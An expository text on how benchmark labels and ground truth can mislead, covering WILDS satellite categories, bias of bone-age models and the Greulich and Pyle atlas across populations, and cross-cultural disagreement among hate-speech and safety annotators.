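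The choice of categories depended partly on whether existing maps could supply enough reliable examples and whether a category would be an interesting challenge for computer vision. "Construction site" and "impoverished settlement", for example, went in partly because a model might need a series of images over time to recognise them. These two considerations had little to do with what the people living in the places pictured would want on a map.

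WILDS then dropped the series and treated each image separately. This makes the task simpler to run, but for categories like these, some errors may be due more to missing information than to a change in time or region.

The 642 annotators, recruited from an online crowd, checked that a feature was present and drew boxes around it. Their judgements affected which places entered the dataset. The maps contained 1,938 usable locations for wind farms in the United States, but the crowd rejected many of them, probably because a thin tower is hard to see from directly above. Most of the barns are in Europe because that is where OpenStreetMap's volunteers had tagged barns.

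*GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) criticises the categories for emphasising industrial features and leaving out small-scale farming. It adds that SatMAE, a later model for satellite images, uses the same categories. *Enabling Country-Scale Land Cover Mapping with Meter-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2022) uses a different list of 24 categories, based on a Chinese national standard, which includes paddy fields, irrigated fields, dry cropland and fish ponds.

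A score on FMoW can show that a model trained on older images does badly on recent ones from Africa, which matters to anyone planning to use it there. Koh and colleagues suggest this is partly because the African images have a different mix of categories, with far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than elsewhere. The score doesn't measure whether the 62 categories are useful for mapping Africa. If no category fits a smallholder's plot, the model never has to identify one, and it could score 100% without helping anyone find small farms.

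### What the collection leaves out

WILDS includes only data sets where shift caused a large drop in performance, so we can't use it to estimate how often shift does harm. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe several data sets they examined and left out. In driving scenes, changes of weather, time or place caused no substantial drop when models had to recognise which objects were present. Many of the shifts they tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops. Records of police stops in New York showed large racial disparities in performance, but these remained when they trained a model on the affected group alone. The data sets they considered weren't a random sample of real uses, so we couldn't estimate the rate of harm by counting failures among them either.

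The same condition excludes the most worrying version of the clinic example, in which the developer labels setting B's patients by A's rule. Her model's score doesn't drop, so the data set would not qualify. If the labels followed B's standard, the score would drop and the data set could be included. A benchmark of this kind can therefore detect a change of convention only if someone has already collected labels under the new convention.

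Changes in the meaning of labels are also hard to fit into the format. Koh and colleagues write that many shifts in medicine come from changes in clinical procedures or in the definition of the label. Such shifts may not meet their third criterion, because if a hospital abruptly changes a procedure, the earlier data may contain nothing from which a model could learn the new relation. They also mention the use of health costs as a label for health need, and class it as an algorithmic problem unrelated to distribution shift. That seems right, since the label was a poor measure of need in the original population too, but it means that better robustness methods wouldn't have helped the patients affected.

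One of the rejected data sets is close to a pure case of concept shift. It records where certain proteins attach to DNA, and the same stretch of DNA can attract a protein in one type of cell and not in another. Koh and colleagues also gave their model a measurement of how accessible the DNA was in each type of cell, which could in principle account for the difference. They still couldn't train a model that worked for all the cell types at once, which was one of their reasons for leaving the data set out. They suspected that the model or its inputs weren't rich enough. If so, better measurements of the cell might turn what looks like a change in the labels into an ordinary difference in the inputs.

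## Do reference values from one population hold in another? The case of bone age

In the clinic example, nobody in setting B had better labels to check against. Bone age is a real case where the labels can be checked, because they are ages and most children have a recorded date of birth. To find out how mature a child's skeleton is, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand and wrist with the pictures in an atlas, usually the one by Greulich and Pyle, and reads off an age. Doctors order the test when a child is very short or reaches puberty early or late, and before some operations on growing bones.

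### From Ohio to a machine-learning competition

The 1959 edition of the atlas has 31 X-rays of girls' hands and 29 of boys'. They come from a study that followed about 1,000 healthy children in northern Ohio between 1931 and 1942. The children were predominantly White and upper-middle-class, according to *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* (Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues, 2026). A bone age of ten therefore means that a hand looks like those of the Ohio children at age ten.

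The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used atlas readings as the ground truth for a 2017 competition. The images came from children's hospitals at Stanford and in Colorado. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that 12,611 images were used for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for the final test. Each model's score was the average difference, in months, between its output and the reading.

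The five best entries scored between 4.2 and 4.5 months, which is probably about as low as the labels allow. Chapke, Mondkar and colleagues (2024), in *The automated Greulich and Pyle*, give the example of an X-ray that one radiologist matches to the picture for 120 months and another to the picture for 132. The average, 126, becomes the label, and a model that picked either picture would be 6 months off. They estimate that a model's error can't fall much below 3.8 months for boys and 4.2 for girls, and they conclude that such models reproduce the radiologists' average and don't show which radiologist was right.

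The score doesn't use the children's true ages, which RSNA (2025) lists as missing from the validation set. The images came from clinical practice, so the children weren't a healthy sample. At another hospital, according to *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment*, doctors ordered such X-rays overwhelmingly for short stature and early or late puberty. Yet *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* describes the RSNA images as a baseline for skeletal development in a healthy population.

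### Why healthy children should match the atlas on average

Doctors measure bone age to find gaps between it and a child's true age, so a gap isn't necessarily an error. A ten-year-old with a bone age of eight is maturing slowly and may need treatment. A model that always returned the child's true age would be useless because it would never show such a gap.

On average, though, early and late maturers among the Ohio children should roughly cancel out, and the same should happen in any healthy population that matures at the same pace. If healthy children elsewhere are on average seven months ahead of the Ohio children, then that is typical there, and doctors should measure a child's delay from that average.

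When a model does the reading, the gap has two parts:

model output − true age = (model output − atlas reading) + (atlas reading − true age)

The competition measured only the first part, the model's error. The second part depends on how well the atlas fits the children. To measure it, researchers need healthy children whose true ages they know.

### One model judged twice

Somasundaram and colleagues collected hand X-rays of 7,189 patients aged 2 to 18 who had come to Cincinnati Children's Hospital after an injury between 2010 and 2020 and whose X-rays were normal. They ran three models trained on the RSNA images: one from Stanford, one from their own hospital, and MedImageInsight, Microsoft's general model for medical images. The table gives the average bias in months. A positive number means the model's output was too high.

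| Comparison | Children | Stanford | Cincinnati | MedImageInsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA test set, against atlas readings | 200 | +0.04 | +0.92 | +3.7 |
| Cincinnati patients, against true age | 7,189 | +7.03 | +3.20 | +4.60 |
| Girls | 3,669 | +5.52 | +1.00 | +4.76 |
| Boys | 3,520 | +8.60 | +5.48 | +4.43 |
| Black | 1,594 | +9.33 | +5.33 | +6.20 |
| White | 5,182 | +6.22 | +2.42 | +3.97 |
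| Hispanic | 216 | +11.81 | +8.24 | +10.17 |
| Non-Hispanic | 6,933 | +6.89 | +3.05 | +4.43 |

The Stanford model is almost unbiased by one standard and seven months too high by the other. If RSNA had scored it against true age, it would have been about four months too low on average. *Deeplasia*, a paper on a later model, reports that the 200 test children had a mean true age of 11.3 years and a mean bone age of 11.0, presumably because many of these patients were maturing late.

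Somasundaram and colleagues think the overestimates in Cincinnati mostly reflect the atlas, because the models had shown little bias on the RSNA test set. This explanation fits the Stanford model better than the others. If we treat each model's bias on the RSNA test set as its own error and subtract it, the atlas accounts for 7.0 months of the overestimate with the Stanford model, 2.3 with the Cincinnati model and only 0.9 with MedImageInsight. The atlas's contribution should be the same for all three because the children are the same, so some of the bias must come from how the models handle these particular X-rays. Radiologists could determine how much by reading a sample of the X-rays with the atlas, but the study didn't include such readings.

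The differences between groups are more consistent across models, because an error that a model makes for every child cancels out when groups are compared. Black children were 2.2 to 3.1 months further ahead of the atlas than White children, depending on the model, and Hispanic children 4.9 to 5.7 months further ahead than non-Hispanic children. Somasundaram and colleagues suggest that the smaller numbers of Black and Hispanic children may be part of the reason. But chance seems unlikely to explain the differences, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any of the three models. White children were also ahead of the atlas, so the racial mix can't explain the whole overestimate.

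*External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment* (Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues, 2026), a study from Leipzig, also used both standards. AI systems differed from three experts' atlas readings of 306 children by about 0.50 years on average, and from the true ages of 1,653 injured children by 0.92 years. Some increase was inevitable because healthy children of the same age differ in bone age. But the systems also tended to overestimate true age, by about 11 months for adolescent girls and 5 months for boys. The models overestimated true age at both hospitals, but the sex that was further from the atlas differed between them.

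### Forty-nine studies of the atlas

Studies in which people did most of the reading give better evidence about the atlas itself. *Is the Greulich and Pyle atlas applicable to all ethnicities?* (Alshamrani, Messina and Offiah, 2019) reviewed 49 studies with 21,081 children and pooled the results of 35. The table gives the average of bone age minus true age.

| Group | Studies pooled | Gap in years | 95% confidence interval |
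|---|---|---|---|
| African girls | 3 | +0.37 | 0.04 to 0.69 |
| African boys | 5 | +0.62 | −0.01 to 1.26 |
| Asian girls | 9 | −0.10 | −0.32 to 0.12 |
| Asian boys | 10 | +0.15 | −0.30 to 0.59 |
| Caucasian girls | 15 | +0.13 | −0.17 to 0.43 |
| Caucasian boys | 17 | −0.10 | −0.24 to 0.04 |
| Hispanic girls | 2 | +0.19 | −0.23 to 0.61 |
| Hispanic boys | 3 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.19 |

Only the gap for African girls is statistically significant. The estimate for African boys is larger, but so uncertain that its interval just includes zero. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the reference values fit African boys, or the Hispanic groups, which few studies cover. The evidence is stronger for Caucasian children, whose intervals are narrower.

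The overall average for Asian boys hides how the gap varies with age. Their bone age was behind by 1.08 years at age 6, 1.35 at 7, 1.07 at 8 and 0.80 at 9, but ahead by 0.50 at 17. Alshamrani and colleagues call all five gaps significant, although their printed interval for age 17 (−0.08 to 0.93) includes zero. The year-by-year figures come from five studies in Taiwan, Hong Kong and India. The same analysis found no significant gap at any age for Asian girls or for Caucasian children of either sex.

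The ethnic groups are also a labelling convention. "Asian" includes children in Israel, Iran and Pakistan as well as China, and "Hispanic" includes children in Spain and Portugal. All the studies that Alshamrani and colleagues cite for African girls were of African Americans.

### Tests in Brazil, Iran and Turkey

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or group not used to build it. Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023) did this in São Paulo with the model that came third in the RSNA competition. They report in *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation* that its average error rose from 4.38 months to 7.68 on 714 local X-rays. One explanation they offer is that Brazilian children differ from American ones. Another is that one radiologist labelled their X-rays, while RSNA's test labels combined six readings, so chance errors in the labels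 probably account for part of the rise.

The model's error did not differ significantly between racial groups, but only 23 patients were recorded as Black. A larger sample would have made this result more reliable, but it would not have shown whether the atlas fits each group, because both the model and the radiologist follow the atlas.

Lotfi, Abolpour and colleagues (2025) wanted a model suited to Iranian children, and trained one on X-rays from two hospitals in Shiraz. In *Potential of Artificial Intelligence for Bone Age Assessment in Iranian Children*, they report an average error of about 0.6 years. But the labels came from two radiologists using the Greulich and Pyle atlas, so the standard was still one from Ohio. The researchers were in much the same position as the developer who retrains her model on blood readings from setting B but uses A's labels.

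A Turkish study, *Automatic bone age assessment* (2025), found a bigger drop in performance. It compared a model trained on public images with radiologists' readings. The model's average error was 6.2 months on public test images and 16.5 months on images from a hospital in Istanbul. Adding the hospital's images to the training data reduced the hospital error to 11.4 months, so local data removed about half of the extra error. The rest may be due to harder images, since some of the hospital's X-rays cut off important joints and others showed a parent's hand. The patients were also far from typical, because doctors had referred 81% of them with a suspected hormonal, nutritional or metabolic disorder.

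### Almost no bias in Korea

A commercial model trained on atlas readings closely matched the true ages of injured children, on average, at two South Korean hospitals. Kim's (2022) thesis, *A Deep Learning-Based Pediatric Bone Age Assessment in Korean Pediatric Population*, reports a bias of 1.3 months at one hospital and 0.04 months at the other.

As with the Asian boys, an average near zero can hide errors in opposite directions. At the first hospital, Kim found that the bias rose with age, roughly as

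bias = −5.3 + 0.061 × age in months

where age is the midpoint between the true age and the model's output. This gives about −1.6 months at age 5 and +5.7 months at age 15. The second hospital had no clear trend, so the evidence that the atlas fits Korean children is better there, at least for both sexes combined.

Kim's group also trained a model on 21,036 X-rays of Korean children without known growth problems, using their true ages as labels. In *Bone Age Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence in Korean Pediatric Population* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), the new model's average error against true age was 8.2 months at one hospital and 9.5 at the other, compared with 10.5 and 11.0 for the commercial model. Pan, Baird and colleagues (2020) had done something similar with X-rays of injured children in *Rethinking Greulich and Pyle*, reducing the error from 12.9 months to 11.1.

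These comparisons favour the new models, which learned to predict true age, the same quantity the test measured. A lower error doesn't establish that a model is better at finding children who mature too slowly. That would require testing it on children with confirmed growth disorders.

### Which explanation fits?

The most popular explanation is that children now mature earlier than they did in the 1930s. Somasundaram and colleagues cite a study of American women in which the average age at first menstruation fell from 12.5 years for those born in 1950–1969 to 11.9 for those born in 2000–2005. Pape and colleagues cite a review in which girls' breast development began almost three months earlier each decade between 1977 and 2013. Possible causes include better nutrition, obesity and stress.

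Some estimates of this trend are too large to fit the bone-age data. Alshamrani and colleagues quote skeletal maturation speeding up by 0.22 to 0.66 years per decade. Over the roughly eight decades between the Ohio children and the Cincinnati patients, even the lower figure would add up to about 1.8 years, three times the Stanford model's overestimate. The trend also can't be the only influence, because the Korean children were recent patients too and their average gap was close to zero.

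Ancestry might explain part of the differences between groups, but "African" ancestry alone can't explain why bone age was well behind true age in Malawi and ahead of the atlas in African American girls. American studies also disagree with one another. In a study that Alshamrani and colleagues reviewed, Zhang and colleagues (2009) found that Black and White children in the United States were both close to the atlas on average, while Asian and Hispanic children were three to five months ahead. The Hispanic result resembles Cincinnati's, but the result for Black children doesn't. Somasundaram and colleagues had no data on income, nutrition or body mass, any of which could differ between the groups they compared.

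The case that poor nutrition and disease delay bone maturation is strongest in southern Africa. In the Malawian study, boys were 1.7 years behind the atlas and girls 1.5. The researchers thought poor nutrition and chronic illnesses such as malaria and diarrhoea probably contributed, though they found no correlation between low body mass index and the size of the delay. The figures probably exaggerate the delay among Malawian children, because the sample ran up to age 28 and included only people whose bones were still maturing, which left out adults who had finished on time. Alshamrani and colleagues rated the study at significant risk of bias.

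*The impact of HIV infection on skeletal maturity in peripubertal children* (Kowo-Nyakoko, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It compared children aged 8 to 16 with and without HIV in Harare, Zimbabwe. Bone age was 1.4 years behind actual age in boys with HIV and 0.4 years behind in boys without it. For girls, the delays were 1.1 and 0.0 years. HIV and being underweight were each associated with a delay after the researchers adjusted for the other and for family circumstances. They used the Tanner-Whitehouse method, which scores individual bones and was originally based on British children, so their figures aren't directly comparable with atlas readings. Still, within the same city, bone age was about a year further behind in children with HIV than in those without it, and girls without HIV showed no delay by a European standard.

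Nutrition could also explain some of the Asian results. Shaikh, Rikhasor and Qureshi (1998) found that Pakistani boys were about a year behind the atlas until age 15 and girls half a year behind until 13, and suggested malnutrition or ill health as the cause. After those ages, both sexes were ahead. Poor nutrition could explain the delay, but it's hard to see how it would also explain the later lead.

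Imaging is a more serious worry for the studies that used models. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, found that the winning RSNA model did well overall on an external test set but had clinically significant biases by sex, age and sexual maturity. When University of Maryland researchers rotated X-rays or changed their brightness or contrast, the same model's estimates were inconsistent, according to AuntMinnie's *bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*. Such effects could explain why three models disagreed about the same children in Cincinnati, but they can't explain gaps that radiologists found by eye.

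Finally, children who visit one hospital after an injury may not represent healthy children. Nobody checked the Cincinnati patients' records for hormonal disorders or treatments that affect bone age. But the Leipzig and Korean samples also consisted of injured children, and the Korean average was near zero, so recruiting such patients doesn't by itself produce an overestimate.

The differences probably have several causes. Earlier maturation probably explains some of the lead in Cincinnati and Leipzig, while malnutrition and disease probably explain much of the delay in the poorest settings. Ancestry may also contribute, but we can't tell how much from these studies.

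### Treatment and asylum decisions

Doctors may suspect a growth disorder when bone age and true age differ by more than two standard deviations. For boys aged 6 to 9, one standard deviation in the atlas is roughly 0.85 years, so the cut-off is about 1.7 years. A seven-year-old boy with the average delay in the Asian studies is already 1.35 years behind. If he were another four or five months behind his healthy peers, his bone age would count as abnormal under the atlas.

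An overestimate has the opposite effect. Suppose a child in Cincinnati is 24 months behind healthy children of the same age. If the Stanford model rates those healthy children 7 months ahead of their actual age, this child will seem only 17 months behind, and a doctor might decide to wait. In a child with early puberty, the same bias exaggerates how far ahead she is and could lead to earlier treatment. Surgeons also use bone age to time operations on legs of unequal length. Human readings aren't a safe fallback, since Pape and colleagues cite a study in which two readers differed by more than two years for 10% of patients with unequal leg lengths.

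Courts and immigration officials instead use bone age to estimate a person's true age, often to decide whether it is above or below 18. According to figures that Alshamrani and colleagues cite, about 95,000 unaccompanied minors came to Europe in 2016, more than half of them from Asia, and many had no valid documents. A child whom officials mistake for an adult can lose access to schooling and healthcare. Officials can also mistake an adult for a child. Govender and Goodier's *Bone of contention* found that the atlas generally underestimates age in South Africa, although it classed some 16-year-olds there as fully mature.

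Correcting for the average gap wouldn't make the method safe for this purpose. In Cincinnati, 95% of the differences between the Stanford model's output and true age lay between −20.5 and +34.6 months. Subtracting the average gap would leave a range of about 27 months either way, so a healthy boy of 16 could still have a bone age of 18. Most of that spread is natural variation between children, which is useful to doctors but causes errors when a court uses bone age to estimate true age.

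### How to separate the causes

No existing study separates these explanations, but one that did might look like this:

1. Recruit healthy children with documented birth dates from schools instead of hospitals. Include families of similar ancestry in different countries, such as Koreans in Seoul and in the United States, and families of different ancestry in the same town.
2. Record height, weight, diet, past illness, family income and stage of puberty, much as the Harare study did.
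3. X-ray every hand in the same way. Ask several radiologists who don't know the children's ages to read the images with the atlas, and run the models on the same images. This would separate the models' errors from the atlas's.
4. Mix in older X-rays of healthy children, so that the same radiologists read several generations. Some already exist. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* lists 2,600 images of normal children born in Paris between 1953 and 1957, and 542 from Rotterdam in 1997.

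If the gap varied with birth year within each place, earlier maturation would be the best explanation. If it varied with diet and illness among children of similar ancestry, the best explanation would be their environment. A gap that remained between ancestry groups with similar upbringings would be evidence of a biological difference, but not proof, because researchers can't measure everything about an upbringing and families who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

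Nutrition is the one cause researchers could test by experiment. *The effect of vitamin D supplementation and nutritional intake on skeletal maturity* describes an earlier study in which malnourished children in rural Guatemala received food supplements. The supplements affected height and weight more than skeletal maturity, so better food might close only part of the gap.

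## When people from different societies label differently, is it error?

Doctors can check a bone age against a birth certificate, but there is no similar record to show whether a comment is offensive. If Singaporeans and South Africans label a comment differently, some of them may have misread it or clicked carelessly, which would be error. But they may also have understood it equally well and applied different standards, in which case it's much less clear that anyone is wrong.

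### The same posts in five countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people from five countries label the same posts. Their data set, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing collection that mostly reflects the United States. They gathered another 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa by searching Reddit and YouTube for hostile terms that local people had suggested. Five people from each of the five countries then labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority choice became that country's label.

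All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country disagreed with the other four, and on the remaining posts the countries split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Some of this disagreement would occur without any cultural difference, because five people are a small panel. To find out how much, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post. These mixed panels agreed about 81% of the time. The average pair of countries disagreed only about two percentage points more often than that. For Singapore and South Africa, the gap was seven points, far too large to be due to chance. Australia and Britain agreed more often than the mixed panels.

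The comparison probably understates the effect of nationality, because the mixed panels contain national differences too. Two panels from the same country would be a cleaner baseline, but would need at least ten annotators per country. On the other hand, Singapore's labels differed most, and its annotators were the only ones who came from the platform Tictag, so some of the difference could be due to who works there.

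Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts to find likely reasons for the disagreement. They attributed 44.3% of it to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong feelings about a divisive topic. Sarcasm was the most common single reason. Someone who misses sarcasm has misread the post, so some apparent differences in standards may be misunderstandings.

Lee and colleagues also asked five language models of the time whether each post was hateful. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each country's labels.

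| Labels from | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Orca 2 | Flan-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| Britain | 79.7 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| Australia | 78.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| South Africa | 78.0 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 66.9 |
| Singapore | 74.7 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 64.1 |

Singapore's annotators agreed with one another less than America's did, which would lower any model's score there. But GPT-4 still matched American labels more often on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% for the United States, 87.1% for Singapore). Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT models are biased towards the core English-speaking countries. Their conclusion fits GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5, which matched Singapore's labels more often than American ones. GPT-4's match with Singapore's labels fell slightly, to 73.3%, when its question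 included "in Singapore".

In *D3CODE* (2024), over 4,000 annotators from 21 countries judged how offensive they found about 4,500 sentences, and the labels from China, Brazil and Egypt were significantly different. The researchers also measured each annotator's moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity, and found that these values shaped the regional differences. They don't regard any group's labels as more correct than another's, and they add that a difference between groups needn't lead to different moderation policies.

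### Tweets in African American English

Sometimes we can tell who misread a sentence. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, Google Jigsaw's public tool for detecting toxic language, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

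They followed the problem from the labels into the models:

1. They took two widely used sets of tweets with crowd labels, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the likelier annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or, in the other set, "abusive" (0.35).
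2. They trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. For "abusive", the second classifier's rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.
3. They ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets. Those in African American English were more than twice as likely to come out as offensive or abusive.

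The correlations alone don't prove that the labels are biased, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues assume that they weren't, on average, and acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of how each community uses rude language. The false alarms in the second step don't depend on that assumption, because they are mistakes according to the annotators' own labels, as they were on CivilComments. These false alarms can't be seen in overall accuracy, since the first classifier got 94.3% of the tweets in African American English right but only 87.5% of the White-aligned ones, presumably because annotators had labelled most of the former offensive.

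In a follow-up experiment on annotators, Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets, and a separate group rated the same tweets with a note of the likely dialect. Without the note, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure was 33.1% with the note, and 30.1% when workers were instructed to consider the author's likely race.

The tweets were the same throughout, so some of the original labels were probably misreadings that a little information corrected. But three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Asking speakers of the dialect what the tweets mean would help separate the two explanations.

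In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five data sets. Unfamiliarity with African American English may only partly explain why annotators mislabel it. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes a 2022 follow-up by Sap's group in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

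### What a majority vote throws away

Suppose 100 people label a comment, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Everyone understands it and nobody is careless.

| Group | Annotators | Call it offensive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| B | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Both | 100 | 41 | 41% |

The majority label is "not offensive", the opposite of what nine in ten members of group B think. Hiring 1,000 people in the same proportions would give the same result, but the label would become "offensive" if group B made up more than about 43% of the annotators. The label therefore depends on who happens to work for the platform. With a small panel, it also depends on chance, because a majority of five people drawn at random from these 100 would call the comment offensive about a third of the time.

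In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement between annotators as noise. She separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", where two or more answers are plausible. She thinks it is reasonable to assume a single correct label for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?", and she wants data sets to include every annotator's label.

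*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the proposal. In the weak version, developers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, perhaps by a weighted vote. In the strong version, they keep all the labels while training and testing the model. The paper doesn't limit the proposal to matters of taste, and cites a study of ovarian cancer grading in which pathologists' agreement had a kappa of just 0.25.

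### Training and scoring on the spread of labels

A classifier already produces a probability for each possible label, so it can learn from a spread of labels without much change. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give a simple method. Let p be the share of annotators who chose each label c, and q the model's probabilities. Training minimises

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c × log q_c

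which is smallest when q equals p. With a majority vote the formula is the same, but p is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest. Here is what two models would lose on the comment above:

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The majority label rewards the model that is almost sure the comment is harmless. The spread rewards the one that reproduces the annotators' division.

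Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on sentence pairs, ratings of politeness, and hard photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is H(p, q) minus its lowest possible value, so 0 is a perfect match. Training on the spread cut the divergence by 13% for the sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for the photographs. They give the average as 32%, but these three figures average about 20%. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the other two. The models were also more uncertain where people disagreed, though the correlation between uncertainty and disagreement was still only 0.28 on the sentence pairs.

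Training on the spread of annotators' labels seems to help more when the examples are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that it added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on ambiguous digits, and much less on the ordinary digits of MNIST.

A spread of 41% would look the same if 41% of each group had found the comment offensive. To show how group B labeled the comment, a data set has to record who gave which label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which models predicted the spread of labels in one task and each annotator's label in the other. One team gave its model the annotators' backgrounds and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most.

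### The case for a single label

A spread of labels gives a careless click the same weight as a considered opinion. Careless annotators are hard to remove because the usual filters flag people who disagree with everyone else. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that some common filters are much more likely than others to remove honest annotators with unusual views. Most of the filters are also much better at detecting random clicking than at detecting someone who always answers "No", and real spammers on subjective tasks are often less random than honest annotators.

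A moderator also has to leave the comment up or take it down, and knowing that 41% of annotators find it offensive doesn't settle which. A threshold of 50% is the same as a majority vote, while a threshold of 30% would protect group B in this case but remove many more comments that most people think are fine. Someone has to choose the threshold, because it can't be derived from the labels. The spread of labels is still useful before the decision, for instance to pick out comments for a person to review.

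Keeping every annotator's labels also costs more. Dorner and Hardt argue for single labels, but they assume that the annotator pool's majority is correct, which is what is in dispute here.

Nationality is a crude way to group people. CREHate's labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. Within each country, agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 in Singapore and 0.46 in the United States. Lee and colleagues note that Singapore has several large ethnic communities whose views they didn't compare. "Singapore's label" for a post is the view of at least three people out of five, so replacing one global majority with five national ones still hides disagreement within each country.

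### Asking the same person twice

An annotator who labels the same comment again some weeks later will repeat a settled opinion but probably not a slip. If each annotator has a fixed view of every comment but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, she will agree with herself in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Two annotators with identical views will also agree 82% of the time, so agreement at that level would not be evidence that their views differ.

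Now suppose the two agree only 60% of the time. On comments where they hold opposite views, they match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If d is the share of such comments, then

0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d = 0.60

and d is about 0.34. They really do disagree about a third of the comments, and the rest of their mismatches are slips. The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that nobody remembers her first answer.

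*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller statistical model based on this idea and illustrates it with two annotators who each rate the same remarks twice. Both times, one finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other doesn't, which is a stable difference. One annotator changes her answer on "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", which is noise. Both change their answers on "Oh, that's just perfect", which suggests that the remark is ambiguous.

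The fourth remark, "Whatever you say, boss", shows a limit of repeated labeling. Both annotators think sarcasm is offensive, but one of them misses it both times. Her answers are as consistent as they would be if they reflected an opinion, and only asking her what she thought the remark meant would reveal the misreading. The labels on African American English may include many mistakes of this type.

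Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. If an error means a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between sentence pairs than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the model). If an error means an answer that the annotator later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for sentence pairs). Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but whether errors seem to come from the sentence pairs or the annotators clearly depends on how you define an error.

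People's agreement with their own earlier labels can be surprisingly low. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts later. The average alpha between a person's two sets of labels was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts, compared with about 0.4 and 0.3 between different people in each group. Much of the disagreement between people therefore came from individuals labelling inconsistently. Some of this inconsistency was probably due to learning, since they had practised in between. Inconsistency may also help explain why a second group of workers couldn't reproduce the votes on hard film reviews.

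### Safety labels for language models

Developers of language models need labels for whether a request or an answer is safe, and recent studies have found similar disagreement over these labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a data set for safety training. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples, even when both came from the same family. The researchers expect human annotators to disagree more.

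A written rule should help, because the annotator then has to decide only whether the text breaks it. *BabelSafe* (2026) tried this in 13 language settings. Ten people judged each sampled text using the relevant rule, and their judgements matched the data set's labels, which a language model had generated, 81.6% of the time. For model answers written to fall close to the boundary of a rule, the figure was 72.6%. Some of these mismatches can reasonably be called errors in applying the rule, either by the person or by the model. But people who think the rule itself is wrong for their country have no way to record that.

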